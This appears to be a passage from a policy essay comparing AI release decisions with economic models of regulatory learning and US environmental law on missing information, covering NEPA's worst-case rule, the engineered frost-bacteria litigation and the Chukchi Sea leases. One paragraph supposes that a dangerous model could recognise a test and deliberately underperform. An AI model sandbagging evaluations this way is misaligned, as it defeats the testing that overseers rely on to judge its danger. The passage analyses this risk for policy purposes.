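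These results favour releasing hosted models sooner and holding back weights, but Gans considers harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyber threats. If the first period of use included a catastrophe, learning from release would do very great damage. He also shows that the case for early adoption depends on the assumption that only use reveals harm. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns as time passes, and find that gradual adoption is best. Both kinds of learning occur with dangerous capabilities. A laboratory trial can measure how much a model helps novices before any public release, but some ways around a safeguard are discovered only when many people attack it.

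*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. It proposes a cap on how far a company may have scaled up a technology by each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. A company with private evidence of danger has a reason to go more slowly than the cap allows, because restraint now preserves the option of stopping later. In the paper's model, such a cap gives the best guaranteed result across everything the company might learn and a wide range of ways its interests might differ from society's. For a hosted model, a regulator could cap the number of users and raise the cap in steps. Publishing a model's weights makes it available to everyone at once, so the cap would have to apply before publication.

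### How far to trust the numbers

The 10% in the worked example is invented, and a real developer would have little basis for a better figure. Economists distinguish risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they do not. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from many past fires, but nobody has a record of many similar AI models, some dangerous and some not, to use in calculating the chance that the next one is dangerous.

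A rough estimate of the probability is sometimes enough to make the decision. When strong safeguards cost 4, they are the cheapest choice at any probability above about 4.7%. Ordinary safeguards are cheapest below about 4.4%, and testing first is cheapest only between those two values. A developer that thinks the probability is somewhere between 5% and 50% can therefore choose strong safeguards without testing first. When strong safeguards cost 8, testing first is cheapest between about 4.6% and 20%, so the same developer could not tell whether to test or to add the safeguards immediately.

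A decision-maker who refuses to guess the odds can compare the worst outcomes. With safeguards at 4, the worst outcome is 100 for ordinary release and 14 for release with strong safeguards. For testing first it is 103, reached if the developer pays for the test, misses the danger and releases the model with ordinary safeguards. This comparison favours strong safeguards, or no release if even 14 is intolerable. But it gives a remote possibility the same weight as a likely one, so applying it consistently would mean rejecting many useful things. Koh and Sanguanmoo's guarantee covers ignorance about the company's knowledge and motives, although it still assumes that the regulator and the company start from a shared probability that the technology is harmful.

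The example also assumes that every dangerous model is equally harmful and equally likely to escape the test. But a model capable enough to recognise a test and deliberately underperform may also be the most dangerous. Suppose the test misses a fifth of dangerous models, and each of these would cause a loss of 300, while the others would each cause a loss of 50. The average loss is still 100, so the cost of releasing immediately stays the same. But with safeguards at 8, the cost of testing first rises from 6.44 to 10.04, which makes it the worst choice instead of the best.

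Errors can be correlated between tests as well. Two tests that each catch 80% of dangerous models catch 96% together if their errors are independent, but only 80% if they miss the same ones. Koh and Sanguanmoo make the related point that a regulator cannot simply add evidence from use to evidence from the passage of time, because new information can change what earlier results meant, for instance when a side effect becomes visible only after years.

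The 90% reduction in loss assumed for strong safeguards may also be too high, since the people most able to cause harm may be the best at getting around them. But this assumption has more room for error, because at a cost of 4, strong safeguards still beat ordinary release if they remove more than 40% of the loss.

The most important weakness is that the table adds up everyone's costs, but the developer makes the decision. Suppose the developer pays the full cost of tests and safeguards but bears only a tenth of the loss. If strong safeguards cost 4, the developer's total cost is 1 for ordinary release, 3.6 for testing first and 4.1 for release with strong safeguards. It would choose ordinary release, which is the worst option for society. If it bore only 2% of the loss and had to add strong safeguards after a positive result, it would be better off refusing even a free test. Reputation and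 conscience also influence developers, as several decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI suggest, but a rule should not depend on them.

Liability could correct this by making the developer pay for the harm. In an earlier version of their paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that mandatory testing alone did not produce the best outcome for society. When tests were cheap, adding liability came close to that outcome, even if developers could not pay for all the damage. The 2026 version also stresses that developers may be more optimistic than the regulator, who cannot observe their beliefs. A company that thinks harm is very unlikely expects to pay almost nothing, so liability may not make it careful enough.

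Guerreiro and colleagues now propose that a regulator either permit a release or require a trial with a limited number of users, and use the results to approve or withdraw the model. The regulator does not need to know the company's beliefs, but it still needs its own estimate of the harm. They cite Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, as an example, although Anthropic restricted that model mainly because of a capability it had already measured. They assume that harm to others grows in proportion to the number of users, which makes a small trial a fairly safe way to learn. This assumption is reasonable for misinformation or fraud, but much less so for biological weapons, where a single user among the first thousand could cause the catastrophe that the trial was meant to prevent.

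## What environmental law requires when information is missing

When a US government agency licenses a nuclear reactor or sprays a forest with herbicide, it often does not know how much damage will follow. From 1978 to 2025, a government-wide rule set out when an agency had to get the missing information before acting, and what it had to publish if it acted without it.

### A duty to examine and disclose

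The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in 1970, applies to major federal actions that significantly affect the environment, including federal approval of some private projects. Before such an action, the agency must publish an environmental impact statement that describes the expected effects, the harm it cannot avoid, and the alternatives. *A Functional Approach to Risks and Uncertainties Under NEPA* (Aagaard, 2012) explains that this requirement makes officials consider the damage before they act and lets the public see what they considered. The Supreme Court has held that once the agency has adequately identified and evaluated the harm, it may still decide "that other values outweigh the environmental costs". But a court can stop an action until the agency has done the analysis, as happened in the 1980s with a planned release of genetically engineered bacteria.

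NEPA contains little about uncertainty. The detailed rules are in regulations that the Council on Environmental Quality, a small office that advises the President, issued in November 1978. President Carter had ordered the council in 1977 to write the regulations and had ordered the other agencies to follow them.

### The 1978 rule, step by step

The rule first required disclosure. An agency evaluating significant harm always had to state in the impact statement any gap it found in the relevant information and any scientific uncertainty.

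The agency then had to decide whether the missing information was "essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives". Suppose it is choosing between two pipeline routes and does not know whether one of them crosses a source of drinking water. The answer could change its choice, so the information is essential. Information that applies equally to both routes can also be essential, because the agency must consider doing nothing as well.

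If the information was essential and the overall cost of obtaining it was not "exorbitant", the agency had to obtain it and put it in the statement. The agency could not lawfully finish its review without that information.

The agency could leave information missing if obtaining it was exorbitantly expensive or if nobody knew how to obtain it. It then had to weigh the need for the action against the risk and severity of the possible harm. If it decided to proceed, it had to include a worst-case analysis and indicate how probable the worst case was. When the information was too expensive, these duties applied only if it was essential to the choice, but when nobody knew how to obtain it, it needed only to be important to the decision.

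### The 1986 replacement

In April 1986 the council replaced this rule but kept the duty to state that information was missing and the duty to obtain essential information unless its cost was exorbitant. In the Federal Register (1986), the council explained that information is "incomplete" if it costs too much to obtain, and "unavailable" if the scientific knowledge, expertise, techniques or equipment needed to obtain it do not exist. The same distinction applies to AI testing, where some gaps are costly to close and others are gaps that nobody has a method for closing.

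The council counted delay and staff time as costs, along with money. It told agencies to judge the cost of a study in light of the needs of the whole programme, but did not require them to weigh that cost against the severity of the possible harm. This is a weakness, because an agency with a small budget could call a study exorbitant however severe the possible harm.

If an agency could not obtain the information, for either reason, the 1986 rule required it to include four things in the impact statement:

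1. a statement that the information is incomplete or unavailable;
2. a statement of how the information is relevant to evaluating reasonably foreseeable significant harm;
3. a summary of the existing credible scientific evidence that is relevant to that harm;
4. the agency's own evaluation of the harm, based on theoretical approaches or research methods that scientists generally accept.

The summary had to include responsible opposing views if they had scientific support, so an agency could not cite only the evidence that favoured its project. The evaluation mattered most, because without it an agency could list its doubts and leave readers to work out the consequences. Some commenters wanted the council to prescribe a method, such as formal risk assessment. The council refused because the gaps in information varied too much and any method it chose might soon be out of date.

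The rule also treated catastrophic harm of low probability as "reasonably foreseeable", provided that credible scientific evidence supported the analysis, that the analysis did not rest on pure conjecture, and that it was within the "rule of reason". Courts had developed the rule of reason in early NEPA cases. Under a 1973 decision, an agency did not have to "foresee the unforeseeable", but it could not skip the analysis merely because it involved some forecasting.

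Commenters asked whether an agency needed credible evidence of harm before any of these duties applied. The council answered that the missing information itself triggered the duties, and that the evidence in the analysis had to be credible. An agency therefore could not use its own ignorance as an excuse to avoid the duties. But a catastrophe that few people had studied could still be hard to include in the analysis, because little evidence about it would exist.

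| | 1978 rule | 1986 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Significant adverse effects | Reasonably foreseeable significant adverse effects, including unlikely catastrophes with credible scientific support |
| Essential information at less than exorbitant cost | Agency must obtain it | Agency must obtain it |
| Information too costly or impossible to obtain | Worst-case analysis | Four statements |
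| Probability of the harm | Agency must indicate how likely the worst case is | Optional, but the council encourages it where the data are reliable |
| Weighing the need for the action against the harm | While the agency prepares the statement | After the statement is complete, in the published record of decision |

Neither version prohibited an agency from acting while information was missing. The council moved the weighing to the end of the process because it thought officials would judge better with the full analysis, and it noted that they could still drop or delay a project at any time.

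Making the probability optional is harder to defend. If an agency says only that a catastrophe is possible but unlikely, readers cannot tell whether it means one chance in a thousand or one in a billion. Even a rough range would help, and the 1978 rule had required some indication of the probability.

### Why the council dropped worst-case analysis

Before 1978, courts often let agencies ignore remote dangers. In 1975, for example, a federal appeals court accepted the Atomic Energy Commission's brief conclusion that a meltdown at two planned reactors was too unlikely to pose much environmental risk. The 1978 rule changed this, and three cases in the early 1980s showed how much.

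*Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983) concerned a deepwater port and oil distribution system at Galveston, Texas. The Army Corps of Engineers, whose permits the project needed, had dismissed the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo in Galveston Bay as a remote possibility. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, accepted for the sake of argument that such a spill was unlikely, but still required the Corps to analyse it because it could happen and could devastate the bay. The court said agencies had to examine only events that were a real possibility, not "phantasmagoria hypothesized without a firm basis in evidence".

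The other two cases concerned plans by the Bureau of Land Management to spray herbicides on forests in Oregon. In *Southern Oregon Citizens Against Toxic Sprays v. Clark* (1983), the bureau argued that it had to analyse a worst case only if it was reasonably probable. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held that an agency could not omit the analysis just because it thought the worst case unlikely. A year later, in *Save Our Ecosystems v. Clark*, the same court wrote that a 1-in-10,000 risk of a catastrophic outcome would require analysis.

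According to Aagaard, agencies, project developers and some commentators thought these decisions were forcing agencies to write about speculative scenarios of little practical value. In 1983 the council proposed guidance that would apply the rule only to harms that passed an initial threshold of probability. Some commenters objected that this would weaken the analysis of unlikely but severe harm, and the council withdrew the proposal in 1984. It then asked the public for ideas. Most of the 161 respondents reported problems with worst-case analysis but accepted that agencies should address possible harm when information was missing.

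The council's 1985 draft would have weakened the rule more than the final version did. It would have required agencies to make only "reasonable efforts" to obtain missing information they judged important. Critics replied that the word "exorbitant" in the original rule was meant to set a high standard, to counter agencies' "demonstrated reluctance to seek out information". The council restored that standard but still removed worst-case analysis, which it called "unproductive and ineffective" and liable to "breed endless hypothesis and speculation".

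The court cases support this criticism only in part. Tankers do spill oil, so the 1986 rule would probably also have covered the spill in *Sigler* as an unlikely catastrophe with credible support. The Ninth Circuit went further, but a 1-in-10,000 risk of catastrophe is not obviously negligible. In a 1980 case on workplace safety, the Supreme Court considered a one-in-a-billion risk of cancer plainly insignificant but thought a one-in-a-thousand risk of death could reasonably count as significant. The Ninth Circuit's figure is much closer to the second. One commenter also told the council that no court had required a worst-case analysis without some scientific opinion, evidence or experience behind it. According to the Federal Register, the council answered that it was changing the rule because the requirement itself was flawed, without saying whether the commenter had read the cases correctly.

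The Supreme Court settled whether agencies must still analyze the worst case in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), which concerned a Forest Service permit for a ski resort in Washington State. The Ninth Circuit had held that the Forest Service owed a worst-case analysis of the resort's effects on mule deer, even though the Council on Environmental Quality had already repealed that requirement. The Supreme Court disagreed and upheld the council's 1986 rule, because the National Environmental Policy Act did not require worst-case analysis and the council was free to replace a requirement it had created itself.

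### The dispute after Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 an oil well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, destroying the Deepwater Horizon rig and causing a huge spill. The law professor Holly Doremus called for the council to restore its original rule, arguing that without it federal decision-makers would ignore "some major and altogether foreseeable risks". Daniel Cole, another legal scholar, supported her, arguing that an agency is more likely to impose extra safety measures if its impact statement includes a worst case. A representative of the Ocean Conservancy, an environmental group, made a similar case to the national commission that investigated the spill. After the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan the following year, Lesley McAllister argued that energy policy must account for worst cases because they do happen.

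Aagaard opposed the idea for three reasons. One is that the worst case is often unclear. Taken literally, the term refers only to severity, so it includes scenarios that almost nobody thinks worth examining. His example is the suggestion that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might produce a black hole that destroys the Earth. If an agency may exclude such scenarios as too improbable, it needs another test for which risks to include, and the worst-case rule loses its apparent clarity.

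Another reason is that uncertainty is everywhere in environmental planning. A programme to manage a river could lower a lake and expose sediment on its shore. The sediment could then dry out and blow away as dust, which could harm people who inhale it if the sediment is contaminated. An agency that had to work out a worst case for every such chain would produce far more material than officials or the public could use.

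Finally, Aagaard objects that agencies have reasons to play down the risks of projects they favour, and tend to be overconfident even when they act in good faith. Opponents have reasons to stress the worst outcome, and people who hear about a vivid danger often pay little attention to how unlikely it is. He expects a worst-case rule to make people argue about which scenario is the proper worst case, at the expense of planning for the range of things that might happen.

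The first two objections have less force against the rule the council wrote in 1978, which required an indication of probability and applied only when the missing information was essential or important to the decision. In 2011, Doremus proposed an even narrower approach, writing that a worst-case analysis is important only when a disaster, such as a well blowout or an attack on a nuclear plant, has a low or uncertain probability. Her proposal answers much of the objection about volume, but someone must still decide what counts as a disaster and which scenarios are too far-fetched.

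The objection about behaviour is stronger because it would apply to almost any wording. But it also counts against giving agencies more discretion, because an optimistic agency can use a flexible standard to conclude that an inconvenient catastrophe is not reasonably foreseeable.

Deepwater Horizon is weaker evidence for a worst-case rule than it first appears, because the Clean Water Act already required BP to plan for a worst-case discharge. BP wrote a plan and the federal regulator approved it, but the national commission found that neither had given it serious attention. Aagaard concludes that the planning failed because people did not comply properly with the rules, and that adding a similar requirement to NEPA would not fix this. The case suggests that a worst-case analysis achieves little unless someone competent checks it, but it does not show that a properly checked analysis would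 have been useless.

Aagaard would instead have agencies consider probability, severity and uncertainty together when deciding which risks to discuss, and then explain how those risks affect the decision. With enough data, an agency could run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs and shows how often each outcome occurs. The method requires numbers for the inputs and assumptions about how they vary, which an agency often lacks when it cannot obtain the missing information.

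### What remains of the rule

The 1986 wording lasted until July 2020, when the council revised all its NEPA regulations. The Federal Highway Administration's appendix *Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) Provisions Covering Incomplete or Unavailable Information* reprints the new version. The four statements and the provision on unlikely catastrophes are almost unchanged, but "unreasonable" replaces "exorbitant" in the cost test. An agency could then refuse to pay for a study whose cost was unreasonable but not exorbitant.

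The appendix also contains model text, on toxic air pollution from vehicles on a proposed highway, that shows how little information the four statements can provide. To predict the effect on health, an agency would have to model emissions, how they spread, how much of them people breathe, and how many people fall ill. Each step adds uncertainty, and a lifetime estimate covers 70 years. FHWA argues that the difference between two routes would probably be much smaller than the uncertainty in the prediction, so the result would not help in choosing between them. This may well be right, but the agency's evaluation of the harm then mostly explains why it has not estimated the harm for that project.

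In 2023 Congress amended NEPA itself to limit when agencies must do new research. When an agency determines what level of review an action needs, it does not have to undertake new scientific or technical research unless the research is essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and its overall cost and time frame are not unreasonable. The old rule had nearly the same conditions, but it required agencies to obtain information when they were met, whereas under the amendment the default is that no new research is required.

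The government-wide rule ended in 2025. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the 1977 order directing the Council on Environmental Quality to write binding regulations. The council concluded that without the order it might lack authority to bind other agencies, and in February it issued an interim rule removing all its NEPA regulations, effective in April. The council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the removal final in January 2026. The council had received about 108,000 submissions, most of them form letters, and did not change the rule in response.

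NEPA still requires impact statements, but courts now review them less strictly. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025), the Supreme Court directed lower courts to give "substantial deference" to agencies' reasonable conclusions in environmental reviews. An agency's judgment that a study would cost too much, or that a catastrophe is too speculative to discuss, is therefore probably harder to challenge now.

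Each agency now has its own NEPA procedures. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*, six departments (including Energy, Defense and Transportation) and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission published changes to theirs on July 3, 2025. Several withdrew all or most of their NEPA regulations and said they would rely on non-binding guidance.

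NASA followed a year later, on July 1, 2026, with a rule that NASA Watch's *NEPA at NASA* (2026) describes as interim final and open to public comment. Under the section on missing information, NASA's *Integrity and completeness of information* (2026), the agency will undertake new research only if it is essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and the overall cost and time frame are not unreasonable. If NASA cannot obtain information at a reasonable cost, or nobody knows how to obtain it, the agency will make clear that the information is lacking.

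This section keeps only the first of the four statements required by the 1986 rule. NASA must disclose the gap, but the section does not require it to explain why the gap matters, summarise the existing evidence or evaluate the possible harm, and does not mention unlikely catastrophes. Other parts of NEPA still require NASA to consider reasonably foreseeable effects, so it cannot ignore a danger just because it has admitted a gap. The new duty is broader in one respect, because it applies to whichever NEPA document is relevant, and this could include the shorter assessments that agencies write for less significant actions. The 1986 rule applied only to full impact statements.

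### Two other approaches

Under the European Union's directive on environmental impact assessment, the developer of a project must first submit a report on its likely effects. The report must describe the main uncertainties and any difficulties the developer met in compiling the information, such as technical deficiencies or a lack of knowledge. This provision does not set a test for when the developer must pay to remove an uncertainty, or require a separate evaluation of what the missing information could mean. However, the report must cover significant harm that could follow if a major accident or disaster struck the project.

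The guidelines for California's environmental review law let an agency stop earlier than the 1986 federal rule did. Under the federal rule, an agency that could not obtain information about a reasonably foreseeable harm had to give its own evaluation based on the evidence it had. In California, an agency that investigates thoroughly and finds an effect too speculative to evaluate should note that conclusion and end the discussion. This avoids pages of guesswork, but readers learn less about a possible catastrophe if the agency too readily calls it speculative.

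## How courts and agencies applied the duty, and whether it improved decisions

In practice, federal judges decided how much a US agency had to find out before it could act, usually after a project's opponents sued. Their rulings show what the duty required in particular cases, and studies of impact statements and lawsuits give some idea of its benefits and drawbacks.

### The first outdoor test of engineered bacteria

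The case closest to an AI release concerned bacteria that nobody could have recalled once they spread. Some common bacteria make a protein around which ice forms on plants. Pendorf (1985), in *Regulating the Environmental Release of Genetically Engineered Organisms*, puts frost damage to crops at $1–3 billion a year. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, altered the bacteria so that they no longer triggered frost, and hoped the new strain would crowd out the natural one. Because the university received genetic research money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), it needed NIH's approval to spray the altered bacteria outdoors.

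NIH had known about the main danger for years. In 1976 it banned all outdoor releases of engineered organisms. In the only impact statement it had written on genetic engineering, it warned that an escaped organism might find a niche, multiply and spread, and that ending the experiments would not stop the spread. In 1978 NIH let its director make exceptions to the ban. Its advisory committee first split 7–5 on the Berkeley test, with two abstentions, after members asked about the lack of information and possible effects on rainfall. The scientists then cut the test from six sites to one. The committee approved it 19–0, and the director gave final approval in June 1983.

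Environmental groups sued, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on the dispute in *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985). The judges found that NIH's whole written consideration of spread was one sentence in the committee's minutes. According to that sentence, insects or air currents might carry some bacteria away from the plot, but very few would travel alive and natural processes would limit their survival. The committee's evaluator had taken it almost word for word from the scientists' own application. NIH had therefore considered how many bacteria might escape, but not what those bacteria might do to the environment.

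The university pointed out that similar bacteria occurred naturally, and that chemically altered versions had caused no harm. The court was not persuaded that this showed how the engineered strain would behave, because the scientists expected it to be more stable and competitive than either.

The missing-information rule applies when an agency writes an impact statement, and NIH had not reached that stage. The dispute was whether NIH had assessed enough to decide that it did not need to write one. The court held that an agency in this position cannot simply state that the effects are unknown, because high uncertainty is one of the reasons for writing a full statement. Kimball (1985) argues in *Deliberate Release of Genetically Altered Frost Inhibiting Bacteria* that once a specific test is imminent, the agency should be able to obtain many details about the organism's ability to survive and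 compete with natural strains.

The trial judge had stopped the Berkeley test and barred NIH from approving any other outdoor release. The appeals court upheld only the first order, so the Berkeley scientists had to wait for an adequate assessment, but NIH could go on approving other tests if it assessed each one properly. NIH also had to consider whether to write a statement covering the whole programme. Judge George MacKinnon agreed with the result but objected to the delay. NIH had invited comments on the test, and the groups had sent none before they sued.

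### What happened to the test

A different agency, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides, authorised the first release. Advanced Genetic Sciences, a company in Oakland, wanted to spray similar bacteria on strawberry plants. EPA told the company it needed a permit and had to supply more information. In November 1985 the agency approved a test with about eight trillion bacteria on a fifth of an acre, surrounded by 15 metres of bare soil (EPA, 1985).

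EPA had data on the question NIH had skipped. The data indicated that the altered bacteria would have no competitive advantage on plants outside the plot, that very few would drift away, and that neither strain caused plant disease. The company also had to sample inside and outside the plot for up to a year or more. A smaller gap remained in the testing. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that EPA had not run its own tests on whether the bacteria could affect frost formation in clouds, but would require air monitoring to measure how many escaped.

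The opponents sued again and lost in March 1986. According to ELR's summary of the ruling, *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986), the court held that EPA could waive data requirements case by case and had done so reasonably. The court also treated EPA's pesticide procedure as functionally equivalent to environmental review, so EPA did not have to follow NEPA exactly. Together, the 1985 and 1986 rulings let an agency approve a release with some data missing, but only after examining any obvious danger.

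That same month, EPA suspended the permit after finding that some of the company's data came from experiments on the roof of its building, not from the indoor tests EPA had authorised. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reports that EPA first accused the firm of falsely documenting the tests, then reduced the charge to inadequate reporting and the fine from $20,000 to $13,000. The court knew about the investigation and postponed its final judgment until EPA had finished. Judges can check whether an agency reasoned sensibly from the data it received, but they cannot easily discover where a company ran its tests.

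The company sprayed its plants in Brentwood, California, in April 1987. The day before, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation, a state judge had refused to stop the test because there was "no credible evidence" that it could cause harm. Lindow began his test five days later, on April 29, almost three years after he had first planned to start. The 1985 ruling explains only part of this delay, since EPA had to develop a procedure and the company had lost its permit through its own conduct.

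### When is missing information essential?

The Chukchi Sea, between Alaska and Russia, has bowhead whales, polar bears and walruses, and possibly a lot of oil. In February 2008 the Interior Department leased parts of it to oil companies. BOEM (2015), a notice by the bureau that manages offshore leasing, counts 487 leases and about $2.7 billion in winning bids. A lease did not entitle a company to drill. Under federal law, the government makes a five-year plan and then sells leases. It must then approve a company's exploration plan before the company can explore, and later its production plan before the company can produce oil.

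In *Native Village of Point Hope v. Salazar* (2010), the U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska reviewed an impact statement of more than 1,800 pages. It contained dozens, perhaps hundreds, of admissions that information about wildlife or the effects of drilling was lacking. The court held that these admissions were not enough, because the agency had never determined whether the missing information was relevant or essential, or whether it would cost too much to obtain. The agency's lawyers argued that the plaintiffs had to prove the information essential. The judge replied that the rule required the agency to decide this and that its lawyers could not supply the missing findings afterwards, and he sent the review back to the agency.

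In a new appendix, the bureau then went through the missing information and concluded that none of it was essential at the leasing stage. The gaps included how many animals of various species lived in the sea, where they were at different times of year, how they fed and bred, and how vulnerable they were to drilling. The Ninth Circuit accepted the bureau's conclusion in *Native Village of Point Hope v. Jewell* (2014).

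The bureau reasoned that a large spill could do severe harm under any version of the lease sale, so details about each species would not help it choose between versions. For other kinds of harm, it relied on laws that protect marine mammals and endangered species, and on the further reviews it would have to do before anyone produced oil. The court agreed that these protections and later reviews made the information less urgent. Because the information was not essential yet, the bureau did not have to work out what it would cost to obtain or write the rule's four statements.

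The argument about spills is open to doubt. The versions of the sale differed mainly in how wide a strip of coastal water they excluded. The National Marine Fisheries Service had recommended the widest strip because endangered and threatened species lived close to shore, so facts about where animals live seem relevant to the choice. The bureau also compared the severity of a spill only between versions in which it sold leases, although it could also have sold none. Postponing research until the production stage is cheaper when most leases will never produce oil, but the plaintiffs pointed out that a lease already gives its owner rights. The government might have to pay substantial compensation if it later cancelled one.

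The plaintiffs won on a different gap, which the bureau had not described as missing information. The bureau assumed throughout its analysis that companies would produce one billion barrels of oil, but internal emails showed that this figure covered only the first field. An analyst had chosen the first field because new estimates for the whole area would not be ready for about two months, and he called the production figures "entirely speculative". The agency's average estimate was 2.37 billion barrels at an oil price of $46 a barrel and 12 billion at $80.

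The Ninth Circuit held that the bureau had chosen its figure arbitrarily. The bureau had argued that one billion was generous because there was less than a 10% chance that anyone would produce oil. The court answered that a low chance of production does not reduce the harm if production occurs. One of the three judges dissented on this point and would have accepted the estimate.

The court treated the two gaps differently because the total amount of oil affected the decision to lease. It explained that the bureau could adequately consider the overall risk of spills only at the lease sale stage, in a passage quoted by a network of environmental lawyers (ELAW, *Native Vill. of Point Hope v. Jewell*, 2014). Later reviews would cover one company's plan at a time.

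The bureau corrected its analysis. Petroleum News reports that the new analysis assumed production of up to 4.3 billion barrels. Earthjustice's *Risks of Arctic Ocean Drilling Highlighted in New Obama Administration Draft Report*, written by the plaintiffs' lawyers, says the draft gave a 75% chance of one or more spills of over 1,000 barrels if companies developed the area. In March 2015 the Interior Department affirmed the sale anyway and again chose its version with the narrower coastal strip. Shell drilled one well that summer, found too little to justify continuing, and left.

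### What the Supreme Court changed in 2025

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board had approved it after writing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit threw out the approval, finding that the board had not adequately analysed the extra drilling and refining the railway might encourage. In May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by eight votes to none.

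Five justices held that courts must defer to an agency's reasonable choices about how far to trace a project's effects and in how much detail. An agency does not have to analyse the effects of separate projects, such as new oil wells that it does not regulate. Even if an impact statement has a defect, a court need not cancel the approval unless there is reason to think the agency might have rejected the project after correcting the defect.

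This last point could matter a great deal when information is missing. The Interior Department affirmed the Chukchi sale even after more than quadrupling the highest production figure in its analysis. A judge applying the 2025 decision might have predicted that outcome and left the original approval in place despite the arbitrary estimate. The ruling in *Heckler* would be easier to defend today, because NIH had failed to examine the effect of spread at all, rather than making a debatable choice about how much detail to include. But a plaintiff would still have to persuade the court that a proper assessment might have changed NIH's decision.

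Courts also often deferred to agencies before 2025. ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Bowen* (1989) summarises a ruling that let NIH rely on its old impact statement for revised guidelines, because new research had not increased the environmental risks beyond those already covered.

### How well impact statements predicted harm

Paul Culhane, Paul Friesema and Janice Beecher checked 239 forecasts from 29 US environmental impact statements against actual outcomes in *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (1987). Fewer than a third of the forecasts were accurate without qualification, but few were clearly wrong, partly because many were too vague for any outcome to contradict them.

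Ralf Buckley (1991) carried out a similar audit in Australia but looked only at testable numerical predictions. He scored each one by how close the actual effect was to the predicted one. Accuracy averaged 44%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. It averaged only 33% when the harm turned out worse than predicted, compared with 53% for the other predictions, so the forecasts were less accurate where errors mattered most. Buckley could include only projects with suitable monitoring data, and those projects may not be typical.

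Both audits examine what the forecasters thought they knew. They do not measure whether agencies were right about which information was missing, and where an agency said it did not know something, there is no forecast to check. The audits do suggest that the gaps an agency declares are only part of the uncertainty in its statement.

Deepwater Horizon is the most serious example. The Washington Post reported in May 2010 that, before the blowout that year, the Minerals Management Service had estimated that a large offshore spill would most likely be 4,600 barrels. The agency expected the oil to largely dissipate within ten days and thought it unlikely to reach land. The government later estimated that about 4.9 million barrels escaped from BP's well, more than 1,000 times the agency's figure.

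The agency had evidence that such a spill was possible. In 1979 a blowout at the Ixtoc I well, on the Mexican side of the Gulf, had released roughly three million barrels. Under the 1986 rule, the agency had a duty to examine a blowout in detail, but it concentrated on the most likely spill and gave readers a figure that was of little use for judging the danger.

A later review did not fill the gap either, because the agency exempted BP's 2009 exploration plan from a separate environmental review and relied on the earlier documents. After the spill, the Council on Environmental Quality examined the agency's practices and recommended a careful review of individual deepwater exploration plans. The Chukchi ruling had a similar weakness, since it allowed the bureau to leave questions open on the understanding that it would answer them later, an approach that works only if the agency actually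 addresses them at the next stage.

### Delay and lawsuits

In 2020 the Council on Environmental Quality reviewed 1,276 impact statements that agencies had completed from 2010 to 2018. The average time from the announcement of a statement to the final decision was 4.5 years, and the median was 3.5. These figures do not show how much time the duty to find missing information added, because they do not separate it from delays caused by funding, design changes and other permits.

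Estimates of how often opponents sue depend heavily on which decisions researchers count. John Ruple and Kayla Race estimate in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (2020) that about one NEPA decision in 450 leads to a lawsuit, but most NEPA decisions are routine and require little analysis. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson (2023) studied 355 large energy and transport projects with full impact statements and found that opponents had challenged 28% of them in court. The second figure is more relevant to a company planning a large and controversial project.

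The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024) examined 387 appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022 and found that agencies won about 80% of them. On average, 4.2 years passed between the publication of the environmental review and the end of the appeal. Supporters of reform see this as a long delay for little benefit, but the high success rate could also mean that agencies prepare better reviews because they expect lawsuits. The cases alone are not enough to tell which interpretation is right.

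### Whether stating unknowns changes decisions

Researchers cannot tell directly from the environmental record whether the missing-information duty improved decisions, because nobody applied it to some projects and exempted comparable ones. They can see the projects that agencies approved after stating a gap, but rarely those that officials or companies dropped early because publishing the gap would have looked bad. Lawsuits are also a poor sample, since opponents are more likely to sue over large and contested projects.

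The two main cases also give mixed evidence on whether the duty improved decisions. EPA had evidence about the spread of the bacteria that NIH had lacked, and the test went ahead with a buffer zone and monitoring. But EPA was acting under a pesticide law with its own data requirements, so the ruling against NIH was probably only part of the reason. In the Chukchi Sea, the courts made the bureau produce a better analysis, but the department reached the same decision. Its officials may have ignored the new numbers, or considered them and still thought the leases worthwhile.

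Tsuda argues in *Administrative Bulkheads* that disclosure affects agencies indirectly. Describing a risk can alert the people who would bear it, and they can then put pressure on the agency or on Congress, which makes officials more hesitant. The argument is plausible when the people at risk are easy to identify, such as the residents of a town near a test site. It is less convincing when the danger is remote, technical or spread over millions of people, and readers of a long report can miss an important admission among hundreds of minor ones. Tsuda therefore proposes that agencies face more demanding procedures when a project could cause damage beyond its own locality.

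The dispute over the frost bacteria affected at least one later company. The Los Angeles Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests* describes how Crop Genetics, which also wanted to test altered bacteria outdoors, met federal officials before it applied for permits. It asked the agencies to help design the experiments and held town meetings near the proposed sites, because it wanted to avoid the protests that had stalled the earlier tests. Audits of impact statements would miss this kind of change because it happened before any statement was written.

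## How pesticide, chemical and drug law treat missing data

In environmental review, a government agency must deal with missing information but may then go ahead anyway. Laws on chemicals, pesticides and drugs put more of the burden on the company that wants to sell the product. They also differ in what the company may do before all the data exist.

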